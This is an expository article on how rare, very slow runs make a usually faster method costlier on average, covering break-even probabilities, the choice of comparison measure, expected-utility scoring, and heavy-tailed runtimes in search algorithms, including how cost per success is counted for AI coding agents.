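# Rare, very slow runs in system comparisons: when the usually faster method costs more on average

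## How a method that is usually faster can cost more on average

A method that finishes first in nearly every run can still take more total time than another method that does the same job, if a few of its runs last so long that they outweigh the time saved in the rest. The problem is old in computer science, where people compare programs by averaging their running times over many runs. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) write in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* that an average running time can "be dominated by extremely rare, extremely long runtimes". The same arithmetic applies when the cost is money or harm.

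Take two methods, A and B. Method A needs 1 minute in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run it needs 10,000 minutes, which is just under a week. Method B always needs 5 minutes. If someone starts both at the same moment, A finishes first 99.9% of the time. Its average is nevertheless

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.999 minutes,

more than twice B's 5. In a typical batch of 1,000 runs, A gains 4 minutes on B 999 times, or 3,996 minutes altogether, and then loses 9,995 minutes in a single run. About 91% of A's total time comes from that one run in a thousand.

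### The terms, on the example

A's expected running time, or mean, is 10.999 minutes. The mean is the sum of each possible time multiplied by its probability, which is also the average time per run over very many runs. The median is the time within which half of all runs finish. A's median is 1 minute, and it would still be 1 minute if the slow run took a year or if slow runs came up 400 times in 1,000.

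Both numbers follow from the runtime distribution, which gives the probability that a run has finished by time t. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, write it as rtd(t) = P(RT ≤ t), where RT is the running time, and recommend estimating the whole curve instead of a mean and a standard deviation. A's curve is zero until 1 minute, jumps to 0.999, and stays there until 10,000 minutes, when it reaches 1. B's curve jumps from zero to 1 at 5 minutes. A is therefore more likely than B to have finished until the 5-minute mark, and from then until 10,000 minutes B is more likely to have finished.

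The mean equals the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1. For A, that area consists of a block 1 minute wide and of full height, and a strip 9,999 minutes long and 0.001 high. The block contributes 1 minute to the mean. The strip contributes 9.999 minutes, though it would be too thin to see on an ordinary plot.

The strip belongs to A's tail, the rare, very large values in its distribution. Here the tail is a single value, 10,000 minutes. A run that long is a rare slow run, meaning that it is unlikely and takes many times as long as a typical run. Real tails usually spread over a range of values, and in a heavy tail the probability falls so slowly as the values grow that the variance or even the mean can be infinite.

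Few people would let A run for a week. They would set a cap on time or cost and stop any run that reached it. A user who stops A after an hour loses only that hour but still has no answer.

### The break-even probability

Write a for the typical cost of the usually faster method, L for the cost of its rare slow run, and p for the probability of that run. Then

mean = (1 − p)a + pL = a + p(L − a).

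Let the rival have a constant cost b, somewhere between a and L. Setting the mean equal to b and solving for p gives the break-even probability, at which the two methods have the same expected cost:

p* = (b − a) / (L − a).

For A and B, this threshold is 4/9,999, or about 1 in 2,500. A's slow run occurs 1 time in 1,000, about two and a half times the threshold, so A takes longer on average. If B's running time also varied, the formula would use its mean in place of b.

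The numerator is the time saved in an ordinary run. The denominator is how much longer a slow run takes than an ordinary one. When L is large, the denominator is close to L, so each tenfold increase in L cuts p* by a factor of about ten. The table keeps a at 1 minute and b at 5. Its last column gives the chance that 100 runs include no slow run when p is at break-even.

| Cost of the slow run, L | Break-even probability, p* | Chance of no slow run in 100 runs |
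|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | about 1 in 25 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 minutes | about 1 in 250 | 67% |
| 10,000 minutes | about 1 in 2,500 | 96% |
| 100,000 minutes | about 1 in 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 minutes | about 1 in 250,000 | 99.96% |

If the slow run takes 100 minutes, anyone who uses the method for an afternoon will find out whether it is slower on average, but if it takes 10,000 minutes, the answer depends on an event that most users will not have seen. *LeapsAndBounds* (2018), a paper on choosing an algorithm's settings automatically, contains the limiting case, a program that takes N seconds with probability 1/N and no time otherwise. Its mean is 1 second for any N, so the slow run can become arbitrarily rare and still contribute the same amount to the average.

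The formula also shows which improvements to A lower its mean most. Cutting its ordinary run from 1 minute to 1 second lowers the mean only from 10.999 minutes to about 10.02. Halving the probability of the slow run lowers it to about 6 minutes, though A is still slower than B on average.

### Why experience with A is a poor guide

The chance that 100 independent runs of A contain no slow run is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. About nine in ten users will therefore see A take 1 minute every time, while the rival takes five times as long. Most of the others, about 9% of all users, will see one slow run, and their average over 100 runs will be 101 minutes. Since A's true average is about 11 minutes, 100 runs give an estimate that is either far too low or far too high, and the low estimate is much more common.

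Even careful measurement with the usual number of runs can miss A's slow runs. *Evaluating Randomized Algorithms*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests about 100 runs for a rough plot of a runtime distribution and 1,000 for a reasonably accurate one. That is sound advice for most of the distribution, but 1,000 runs of A have a 37% chance of including no slow run.

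Psychologists have used small gambles to study how people choose when some outcomes are rare. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, where people are told the odds, from decisions from experience, where they know only what has happened to them, as when someone decides whether to back up a hard drive. In a typical experiment, participants see two buttons on a screen. Each click draws a payoff from a hidden distribution, and participants can take as many free clicks as they like before making one choice that counts.

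One of the gambles has almost exactly the same form as A against B. People choose between a 10% chance of losing 32, and otherwise losing nothing, and a sure loss of 3. The break-even probability is 3/32, or 9.4%, so the gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports that most people who read the odds take the sure loss, while most people who learn by clicking take the gamble. Across many studies that used clicking, choices from description and from experience differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe.

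Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar attribute it to sampling error, because people draw few samples and small samples tend to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. For users of A the dispute hardly matters, since sampling error alone is enough to mislead nine in ten of them, though it matters more for the tenth, who has seen a very slow run. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found in an experiment that people underweight a rare event less when it is also extreme, as a week-long run certainly is among one-minute runs. Someone who has seen one such run in 100 has also seen it at ten times its true frequency, and may well abandon A even where A is the better choice.

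### Slowness from chance and slowness from the input

Nothing so far depends on why A is sometimes slow. Each run might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking 10,000 minutes, whatever the input. Or one job in 1,000 might be hard for A and take 10,000 minutes on every run, while every other job always takes 1 minute. Over a long stream of new jobs, both cases give the same runtime distribution and the same mean.

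Restarting a slow job helps if the slowness comes from chance, but not if it comes from the input. In the first case, a user who stops the slow run and starts again will have an answer a minute later with probability 99.9%. In the second, the new run will be just as slow. Ten thousand test runs of one job would almost certainly expose slowness that comes from chance, but they would miss slowness that comes from the input unless the tester happened to pick a hard one.

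Programs that draw random numbers as they work supply the clearest cases of chance. Such randomness often makes a program faster, and Feigenbaum and Lagarias (1992), in *Probabilistic Algorithms for Speedup*, name the price: "the possibility of occasional very long computations or of occasional errors". A Las Vegas algorithm pays only in time. By Hoos and Stützle's definition, any solution it returns is correct, and its running time on each given input is a random variable. (The definition does not promise that it will always return one.)

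A randomized version of quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, has rare, very slow runs. The program picks an element at random as the pivot, splits the remaining elements into those smaller and those larger than the pivot, and sorts each part in the same way. Good pivots split the list near the middle. If every pivot is the smallest or largest element left, each split removes only one element, and the work grows with the square of the list's length. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the expected time is proportional to n log n for any list of n elements, but for every list some rare sequences of random choices lead to a time proportional to n². The expected time includes those sequences, so they must be too rare to add much to it. A method with a very slow worst run can still be the right choice if p is far enough below p*.

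Quicksort also shows how slowness on particular inputs can turn into occasional slowness on any input. A version that always uses the first element as its pivot is slow every time it sorts a list that is already sorted. With a randomly chosen pivot, that list is no longer slow every time, but every input has a small chance of a slow run. This is why the notes for Stanford CS161, an algorithms course, stress that the analysis keeps the worst possible input fixed and averages only over the program's random choices. Averaging over all possible inputs would give a different quantity.

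Pooling runs on different inputs can produce a pattern that no single input shows. Hoos and Stützle demonstrated this with WSAT, a randomised program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran it on 100 formulas of 100 variables each. On a single formula, the running time is close to exponential, so the chance of success in the next step is the same however long the search has lasted, and there is no best moment to give up. But the curve averaged over all 100 formulas appears to show a best moment at about 750 steps, because the formulas differ in difficulty and a cap at that point favours the easy ones at the expense of the hard ones. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) finds long tails in the running times of programs of the same family.

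Code can also run slowly on certain inputs without any randomness. On 2 July 2019, a badly written text pattern in a firewall rule exhausted the processors at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other sites, because matching the pattern required excessive backtracking. It was the company's first global outage in six years. A cause shared by many machines can slow them all at once, whereas independent slow runs occur one at a time. The mean per run does not distinguish these cases.

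AI agents that write software show both sources of variation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 programming problems to agents built on eight language models and ran each agent four times on each problem. They measured cost in tokens, the units of text for which providers charge. Costs varied with the input, and runs on the most expensive problem used, on average, about 7 million more tokens than runs on the cheapest. Runs of the same problem differed by a factor of up to 30, although the most expensive of the four typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. The more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and accuracy levelled off as spending rose. These results show wide variation, but four runs are far too few to catch a problem's 1-in-1,000 run, so whether a rare run ever dominates the mean remains open.

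The wording of the task also affects token spending. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cut full task specifications down to a plain prose description and found that token spending rose by 29.7%, with an increase on every task measured. This was a general increase rather than a rare event.

### Time, money and harm

The formula works in any unit, as long as a, b and L all use the same one. If computing costs 10 cents a minute, A costs $1.10 per run on average and B costs 50 cents, so A still costs more. The result can change when the loss is not proportional to the time. Graham and colleagues describe a delivery service that has to send its drivers out at some point, whether or not the program has finished planning their routes. For such a user, L should include the cost of bad routes as well as of computing time.

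The same calculation applies when the rare event is a harmful failure instead of a slow run. Suppose that A handles a task for $1 and B charges $5, but A very occasionally destroys a customer's records, at a loss of $1 million. That loss, the severity of the failure, replaces L, so the break-even probability is about 1 in 250,000. A customer who has used A for 1,000 tasks without trouble has saved $4,000 but has almost no evidence about whether the failure is rarer than that.

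## Choosing what the comparison should measure

Comparing two methods means reducing hundreds of running times to one or two numbers, and for A and B the choice of measure determines which looks better. The table lists eight common measures. Deadlines and percentiles each appear twice because their results depend on the deadline or percentile used.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | Better |
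|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How much time does each run cost over very many runs? | 10.999 min | 5 min | B |
| Median | Within what time do half the runs finish? | 1 min | 5 min | A |
| Share of runs won | Which method usually finishes first? | 99.9% | 0.1% | A |
| Geometric mean | By what factor do the methods typically differ? | 1.009 min | 5 min | A |
| Trimmed mean, without the fastest and slowest 1% | What is the average once the extremes are gone? | 1 min | 5 min | A |
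| Chance of finishing within 2 minutes | Will the answer come in time? | 99.9% | 0% | A |
| Chance of finishing within 10 minutes | Will the answer come in time? | 99.9% | 100% | B |
| 99th percentile | Within what time do 99% of runs finish? | 1 min | 5 min | A |
| 99.95th percentile | Within what time do 99.95% of runs finish? | 10,000 min | 5 min | B |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | How bad are the bad runs? | 1,000.9 min | 5 min | B |

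Six of the ten rows favour A. In all six, A's score would change very little or not at all if its slow run lasted a year instead of a week.

The median suits someone who wants to know how long a typical run will take. The share of runs won suits a race, where only the finishing order matters, so a 4-minute lead for A counts as much as a 9,995-minute lead for B.

The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n running times. It is useful for ratios, because doubling one time and halving another cancel out. But it averages the logarithms of the times, so a rare run of 10,000 minutes raises it very little. For the geometric mean to favour B, A's slow run would have to last more than 5 to the power of 1,000 minutes, a number with 699 digits, or slow runs would have to make up about 17% of A's runs, which would raise A's arithmetic mean to about 29 hours.

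A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the fastest and slowest runs. Trimming makes sense if the extreme values are measurement errors, such as a run during which someone unplugged the machine. If the method itself causes the slow runs, trimming removes the runs that make A slower than B on average.

Slow runs affect a percentile only if their share of all runs is larger than the share above that percentile. The 99th percentile has 1% of runs above it, and only 0.1% of A's runs are slow, so they don't affect it. Even A's 99.9th percentile is 1 minute. Slow runs do affect the chance of meeting a deadline, but for any deadline from 5 minutes up to 10,000, B's chance is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than A's. This measure also counts a run that misses the deadline by a second the same as one that misses it by a week.

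The average of the worst x% of runs, known in finance as expected shortfall, depends on both how often slow runs occur and how long they last. Slow runs make up a tenth of A's worst 1%, and the rest are ordinary one-minute runs, so the average is about 1,000 minutes. At x = 100%, the measure is the mean. As x shrinks, A's slow runs must be rarer for it to beat B. The break-even probability is x times p*, the break-even probability for the mean, so at x = 1% A would need fewer than one slow run in about 250,000. This is too strict for a user who only wants to keep total running time down. If A were slow once in 10,000 runs, its mean would be 2 minutes, well below B's 5, but its worst 1% would still average about 101 minutes.

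### When the mean is right

The mean run time multiplied by the number of runs gives the expected total time, which matters to whoever pays for all the runs. The mean is the right measure if there are many runs, their times add up, and nobody can end a run early.

The rarer the slow run is, the more runs it takes to count as many. Nine in ten users see no slow run in 100 runs, so someone who will do the job only 100 times will probably save time with A. Over 10,000 runs, B has a 97% chance of taking less total time.

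A user's total wait is not always the sum of the run times. Suppose a user starts 100 jobs at once on 100 machines and needs all the results before going on. The wait lasts as long as the slowest job. With B it is 5 minutes. With A it is usually 1 minute, but in almost one batch in ten it is a week, so the expected wait is about 953 minutes. A's mean of 11 minutes per run greatly understates its disadvantage in this case.

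The third condition is the one users of computer programs can most often avoid, because they can stop a run that takes too long. The argument against using the mean starts from this ability.

### The case against the mean

Graham and colleagues open with an example of two solvers run on 100 integer programs (optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers). One solver finishes 99 of them in a second each but has not finished the last after 10 days. The other has solved none of the 100 after 10 days on each.

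Most people would choose the solver with 99 answers, even though we can't tell from the story which solver has the lower mean. The solver with 99 answers might need 100 years for the last problem, and so average about a year per problem, while the other might have solved each problem just after the tenth day. If a bug kept all the unfinished runs from ever ending, both means would be infinite, but hardly anyone would conclude that the solvers are equally good.

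Graham and colleagues conclude that a very long run has a limited effect on the user, because the user will eventually give up and try something else. A chip maker checking a new processor design can wait a good while for the verification program to finish, but at some point it has to ship the design unverified or scrap it, so a run of a trillion years is no worse for the company than a run of a thousand years.

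To turn this into a way of scoring methods, they adapt the theory of expected utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. They set out six axioms, or conditions on a user's preferences. In plain words, with X, Y and Z standing for any methods:

- Transitivity: a user who likes X at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, likes X at least as well as Z.
- Monotonicity: between two lotteries that each run either a better or a worse method, the user prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the better method.
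- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, then some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the user would accept some lottery in place of each possible running time, then making all those swaps at once leaves the method exactly as attractive as before.
- Eagerness: a method that always takes t minutes is at least as good as a method that never takes less.
- Relevance: solving the problem before time runs out is strictly better than not solving it.

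Several measures in the table break these rules. The share of runs won is not transitive. If X takes 1, 6 or 8 minutes with equal probability, Y takes 3, 5 or 7, and Z takes 2, 4 or 9, then Y beats X in five pairings out of nine, Z beats Y in five out of nine, and X beats Z in five out of nine. The median breaks monotonicity, because a method that is slow in 10% of runs ties with one that is slow in 40%. The mean breaks continuity if some runs may never end. Any chance of an endless run, however small, makes the mean infinite, so no lottery that includes such a run can be exactly as good as a method with a finite mean.

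The main result is that a user who satisfies all six conditions must rank methods by expected utility. Each running time has a utility, and a method's score is the probability-weighted average of those utilities. Utility is 1 for an immediate answer, never rises as the wait grows, and reaches 0 when time runs out. To measure the utility of an answer after t minutes, we can offer the user a choice between that answer and a lottery. The lottery gives an immediate answer with probability p, and otherwise the user waits until time runs out and gets no answer. The utility is the value of p at which the user has no preference between the two.

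Take u(t) = exp(−t/60), with t in minutes. An answer after 1 minute is then worth 0.983, after 5 minutes 0.920, after an hour 0.368, and after 10,000 minutes practically nothing. The scores are

A: 0.999 × 0.983 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 0.982

B: 0.920

and the verdict reverses. If A's slow run never ended at all, its mean would be infinite and its score would still be 0.982. For B to win on this measure, slow runs would have to make up about 6.4% of A's runs, compared with 0.04% when the mean decides.

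This utility function describes a user who gets the full value of any answer that arrives before they give up, but who does not know when they will give up. If the user knows only that this will happen after 60 minutes on average, Graham and colleagues recommend the probability distribution that adds the least further information, which is the exponential. The utility of t is then the probability that the user is still waiting at time t, and A's score of 0.982 is the probability that A finishes before the user gives up. If the user knows only the latest possible cut-off, utility should fall in a straight line to zero at that time. If the user knows only the cut-off's order of magnitude, utility in the simplest case halves whenever the running time doubles.

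Expected utility can favour B. If the user needs the answer within 10 minutes and gains nothing from having it sooner, utility is 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards, so expected utility is 0.999 for A and 1 for B. B can also be better when the answer is valuable enough. Suppose that computing time costs the user money, that an answer is worth v minutes of it, and that the user stops any run after an hour and does not try again. The average net gain, in minutes, is then 0.999v − 1.059 for A and v − 5 for B, so B is better once v exceeds about 3,940. At 10 cents a minute, that is an answer worth about $394.

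### Penalised averages

Organisers of solver contests have to score runs that they stopped early. The simplest way is to count each of these runs at the cap. With a one-hour cap, A's slow run counts as 60 minutes and A's average is 1.059 minutes. A run that fails then scores the same as one that succeeds in the last second. Graham and colleagues show that anyone who minimises this capped average behaves as if the answer had no value, in which case there would be no reason to run the program.

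Penalised average runtime, or PAR, counts a stopped run as c times the cap. The 2021 International SAT Competition, a contest among programs that, like WSAT, solve logical formulas, used c = 2. Another common choice is c = 10, known as PAR10. With a cap of κ minutes, PAR ranks methods as if an answer were worth (c − 1)κ minutes of computing. If the cap is one hour, an answer is therefore worth one hour of computing when c = 2 and nine hours when c = 10.

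Graham and colleagues object that c is arbitrary and that, when c is greater than 1, a program's score can improve just because the organisers raise the cap. Method A shows both problems when only the cap changes. Under PAR10 with a one-hour cap, A scores 1.6 minutes and beats B. With a cap of 600 minutes, A scores 7.0 and loses to B. With a cap just under 10,000 minutes, A scores about 101, but with a cap just above that, the slow run finishes, the penalty disappears and the score drops to 11. A user who knows what an answer is worth can avoid this by stating that value directly instead of letting the penalty and the cap determine it.

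### How much the choice matters in practice

The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition imagined two solvers that both solve the same 100 formulas, one in 1,000 seconds altogether and the other in 100. The faster one is clearly better. But if the slower one also solves a 101st formula that the faster one fails to solve, the organisers concluded that the answer probably depends on the user. Some contests have stopped using scoring formulas and asked a jury of researchers to judge instead.

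Graham and colleagues re-ranked the entrants in the Parallel Track of the 2021 competition under different utility functions, and no two functions produced the same top three. They chose this track because it had few entrants and was easy to plot, and they report similar results for the other tracks. Contest entrants are often close in quality, though, so a user who picked the wrong winner might not lose much.

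A second experiment does measure the loss. The researchers used the running times of 972 configurations of minisat, a SAT solver, on 20,118 formulas. They found the best configuration for each of four utility functions, then scored it by the other three. In the table, 1.000 is the highest score any configuration reached under the user's actual function.

| User's actual utility | Chosen for uniform | Chosen for exponential | Chosen for Pareto | Chosen for log-Laplace |
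|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.976 | 0.705 |
| Exponential | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.995 |
| Pareto | 0.998 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Log-Laplace | 0.649 | 0.994 | 0.630 | 1.000 |

The uniform function is the straight line, and the exponential has the shape used above for A and B. The Pareto function stays at 1 up to a reference time and then falls like a power of the running time. The log-Laplace function falls in the same way but also gives extra utility to answers that come before the reference time. In the worst case, a user with log-Laplace preferences who picked the best configuration for Pareto preferences would get 63% of the attainable utility. Mistaking exponential preferences for log-Laplace ones, or the reverse, loses almost no utility. The experiment covers only one solver and one kind of generated formula.

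### When the user cannot walk away

All of this depends on the user being able to stop. The scale runs from 1 for an immediate answer to 0 for no answer, so a slow run with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can lower a method's score by at most 0.001, however long it takes. In the example, B scores 0.062 lower than A, so a slow run that rare could not close the gap.

Graham and colleagues explicitly assume that someone running a program can see that a run is going badly and settle for a smaller loss. They contrast this with an investment that will either gain $1 million or lose $10 million, where the investor has no such option. When they extend the theory to answers of differing quality, they also assume that a default answer is always available, so answers worse than the default never count.

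For a solver working on a puzzle in isolation, it is reasonable to assume that the worst outcome is a run without an answer. This assumption fails when a bad run does damage, because stopping the program limits further damage but does not undo what has already happened. A faulty payment program may send the same transfer repeatedly, and a clean-up script may delete the wrong files before anyone notices. Some failures of AI agents also cause damage that stopping them does not undo.

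Expected utility can still handle such cases, since the first four axioms guarantee that some utility function exists, but utility can no longer have a floor at zero. Suppose that A's rare run does lasting damage instead of just taking a week, and that the damage has a utility of −D. A's score becomes 0.982 − 0.001D, which falls below B's 0.920 once D exceeds about 62. B is therefore the better choice if going from no answer to the damage is more than about 62 times as bad as going from an immediate answer to no answer. Losing a customer database could easily be that much worse than failing to get the solution to a puzzle.

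The independence axiom also becomes easier to doubt. Experiments going back to the 1950s have found that people violate it, often to avoid the worst outcome. Graham and colleagues reply that users of programs have less reason to violate it, because they can limit their losses as they go. That reply doesn't apply to users who can't. If such a user would give up a good deal of ordinary speed to avoid a disastrous run, they might reasonably look at the average of the worst 1% of runs, even though that measure violates the axioms.

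### Tasks that can fail

Methods A and B always produce a correct answer eventually, but AI agents often stop before finishing the task. Anyone comparing the agents' costs has to decide how to count the money spent on failed runs, and two papers from the summer of 2026 do this in opposite ways.

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same six-step job in an online code repository. They varied the language model, the way the model reached its tools, and the scaffolding (the software that passes the model's commands to those tools and returns the results). They computed cost only over runs that completed the job and reported the completion rate separately, because a failed run delivers nothing, so its cost per unit of work is unbounded, and an average of failed and successful runs describes neither.

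Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, add up the tokens of all runs, including failures, and divide by the number of solved tasks. They argue that this is what a user pays for each success. They ran two models in three scaffoldings on 50 command-line tasks. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffolding OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000, although their success rates were 50% and 48%. The gap arose because OpenCode used more tokens at every step, not because of a rare run. A 15-minute cap on each trial limited how many tokens any one failure could use.

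The two rules can give very different results for method A when a stopped run counts as a failure. With a one-hour cap, A takes 1 minute on average over completed runs, and 1.06 minutes per success when the total includes time spent on stopped runs. With a cap of 9,000 minutes, the average over completed runs is still 1 minute, but the total per success is about 10 minutes, twice B's. Averaging only completed runs leaves out the time spent on A's rare slow run, and the completion rate of 99.9% doesn't show how much time the remaining 0.1% took.

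*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) justifies the rule of dividing by successes for language models. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability R, a user who keeps trying until one succeeds needs 1/R attempts on average. If each attempt costs C on average, one correct answer costs C/R on average, which is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

Ignoring failures can make a weak system look efficient. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compares a small coding model with a larger one on the same tasks. The small model took 64 seconds per attempt and the larger one 226, but the small model succeeded in only 12.8% of its runs, compared with 38.5% for the larger one. The gap was therefore much narrower in time per solved run, at 496 seconds against 589, and the small model solved no task that the larger one didn't. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that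 an agent can appear to save money because it fails early.

In other settings, failed runs are the expensive ones. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that failed runs lasted about four times as long as successful ones and cost 27% more. Alier Forment and colleagues also found that the median failed run used more than twice as many input tokens as the median completed run. When their agents reached the repository through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that gives a model a catalogue of tools, 12.9% of the money went on failed runs. When the agents used ordinary typed commands, the figure was 2.2%, although each group had 3 failures in 19 runs. Including the money spent on failed runs would raise the average cost of a completed job by about 15% with the protocol and 2% with typed commands.

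The cost per success is a kind of mean, so with only 19 runs, a single expensive run can determine the result. In the same data, the wasted share in the first group was above 40% until the researchers found a mistake in one configuration and repeated the run. A share that high would have raised the cost per success by at least two-thirds.

Alier Forment and colleagues and Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, both report medians to limit the effect of extreme runs. Wu and colleagues count failed runs, since those are billed too, but choose the median because a few hard problems inflate the mean. The median suits their question, which is how the programming language affects a typical problem, but it is a poor guide to a bill. In the repository study, a small model using the Codex scaffolding took 2.4 million tokens to complete the job in one run.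 The median for Codex's six completed runs was about 93,000 tokens, but that single run raised their mean above 400,000.

Other papers also differ on whether to count failed runs. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) averages tokens over successful runs only, but always reports the success rate with that average. *SkillJuror* (2026) divides the cost of all attempts by the number of passes. *SkillJuror*'s measure is better for someone who has to pay for the failures, and reporting the success rate beside it lets readers see whether a high figure comes from costly attempts or from frequent failures.

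Even so, C/R is the expected cost of a success only if a retry has the same chance of succeeding as the first attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times, but it solved 47.5%. Some tasks are therefore easy for the model and others very hard, and a task that has just failed is more likely than average to fail again. For a user who needs every task done, the pooled cost per success understates the cost of the hard ones.

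The formula also counts only the running cost of a failed attempt. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended without any error after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a retry would start from incorrect data. If a failure does damage worth D on average, the cost per success is (C + (1 − R)D)/R. At a success rate of 66.5%, there is about one failure for every two successes, so the damage adds about half of D to the cost per success.

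## Where very slow runs come from, and how heavy their tails are

Method A's slow runs all last 10,000 minutes, so its mean is easy to work out. A real program's mean running time depends on how quickly runs become rarer as they get longer. In some programs they become rarer so slowly that even 10,000 test runs don't give a reliable average.

### Ten thousand runs on one problem

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran backtracking searches thousands of times on the same problem. A backtracking search builds a solution one choice at a time. When it reaches a dead end, it undoes the latest choice and tries an alternative, which counts as one backtrack. The program ranks the choices by a rule of thumb, and the researchers made it break ties at random. Only the tie-breaking varied between runs, so every difference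 in length came from chance. The program keeps track of what it has tried, so each run would eventually find a solution.

One of the problems, quasigroup completion, resembles a sudoku without the boxes. The program has to fill an 11-by-11 grid so that each of 11 symbols occurs once in every row and column, and 30% of the cells are already filled. In 10,000 runs on one grid, half needed at most 1 backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. The unfinished runs alone add at least 0.005 × 100,000 = 500 backtracks to the mean, so the mean is at least 500 times the median, compared with 11 times for A.

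On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, and 5% had not finished after 1,000,000. Those 5% alone bring the mean to at least 50,000 backtracks.

The researchers also plotted the running average of the quasigroup runs. For an ordinary distribution, such a plot wobbles at first and then flattens out. This one never settled, because an occasional run was long enough to shift the average. The median, however, soon settled at 1. Others working on hard search problems had noticed the unstable mean earlier, and many had switched to reporting the median.

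### Power-law tails

Gomes and colleagues describe these distributions with a power law. A distribution has a heavy tail in their sense if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α),

where X is the length of a run, C is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 2. A tenfold increase in length divides the probability by 10^α, however long the run already is. With α = 0.5, runs over 10,000 minutes are about a third as common as runs over 1,000. The tail of a normal distribution falls much faster. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. For the Cauchy distribution, which has α = 1, it is 6%, and for the Lévy distribution, with α = 0.5, it is 35%.

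The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The variance is infinite for α ≤ 2, and the mean is also infinite for α ≤ 1. The mean equals the area under the curve P(X > x), and the area under x^(−α) grows without limit as x increases unless α > 1. The threshold is higher for the variance because it depends on squared run times, which give long runs more weight.

A coin-tossing game has such a tail. A player starts at zero, moves one step right for heads and one step left for tails, and stops on returning to zero. The player is certain to return, but the expected number of steps is infinite, and α is 0.5. When Gomes and colleagues simulated 10,000 games, half ended after 2 steps, 1% took more than 5,000 and about 0.1% took more than 200,000.

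On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power-law tail is a straight line whose slope gives α. The researchers found nearly straight lines for most of the solvable problems they tried, provided the problems were large enough to need a lot of searching. Their eight estimates of α ranged from 0.10, for a problem about a computer's use of its registers, to 0.67, for a logistics plan. All eight are below 1, which is consistent with an infinite mean. The estimates rest on incomplete data, because the researchers usually stopped runs after a million backtracks to avoid getting stuck. They adapted the standard estimator to allow for this.

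A grid has a finite number of possible fillings, so the straight line must eventually bend down, and the true means are finite. But the number of fillings grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a realistic search rarely gets near the limit. In practice, an infinite mean in the model therefore corresponds to an average that keeps rising for as long as the experiment runs.

### When the cap decides the average

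The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. Suppose that a method always takes at least 1 minute and that P(X > x) = x^(−0.5) from there on. Its median is 4 minutes, slightly better than B's 5. If the tester stops every run at c minutes and counts stopped runs as c, the expected average is the area under the curve up to c:

1 + ∫₁ᶜ x^(−0.5) dx = 2√c − 1.

| Cap, c | Share of runs stopped | Average |
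|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 33% | 5 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 10% | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 minutes | 1% | 199 minutes |
| 1,000,000 minutes | 0.1% | 1,999 minutes |

This method has a lower average than B if the cap is below 9 minutes and a higher one if the cap is above 9 minutes. An average of 19 minutes therefore mostly reflects the tester's choice of cap. Method A's average also rises with the cap, but it stops rising at 10.999 minutes, when the cap reaches 10,000 minutes.

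Removing the cap doesn't help, because the average then usually grows with the number of runs. In half of all samples of 100 runs, the longest run exceeds about 21,000 minutes, which alone adds about 210 minutes or more to the average. With 1,000 runs, the longest exceeds about 2.1 million minutes in half of samples and adds more than 2,000 minutes to the average.

A method with a heavy tail can still be faster than B on average. If its run times follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 minute and α above 1, their mean is α/(α − 1) minutes. At α = 1.5 the mean is 3 minutes, so the method is faster on average even though its variance is infinite. The two methods break even at α = 1.25, where the mean equals B's 5 minutes and the heavy-tailed method still finishes before B in 87% of runs.

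### How one early mistake becomes a very long run

In many search problems, a few choices determine nearly everything else. Once a school has placed its most awkward classes, for example, the rest of the timetable may be easy to fill in. A search that makes these choices first, and makes them well, finishes almost at once. But if an early choice is wrong, there may be no way to fit in the remaining classes, and the program will try every arrangement of them before it goes back to change that choice.

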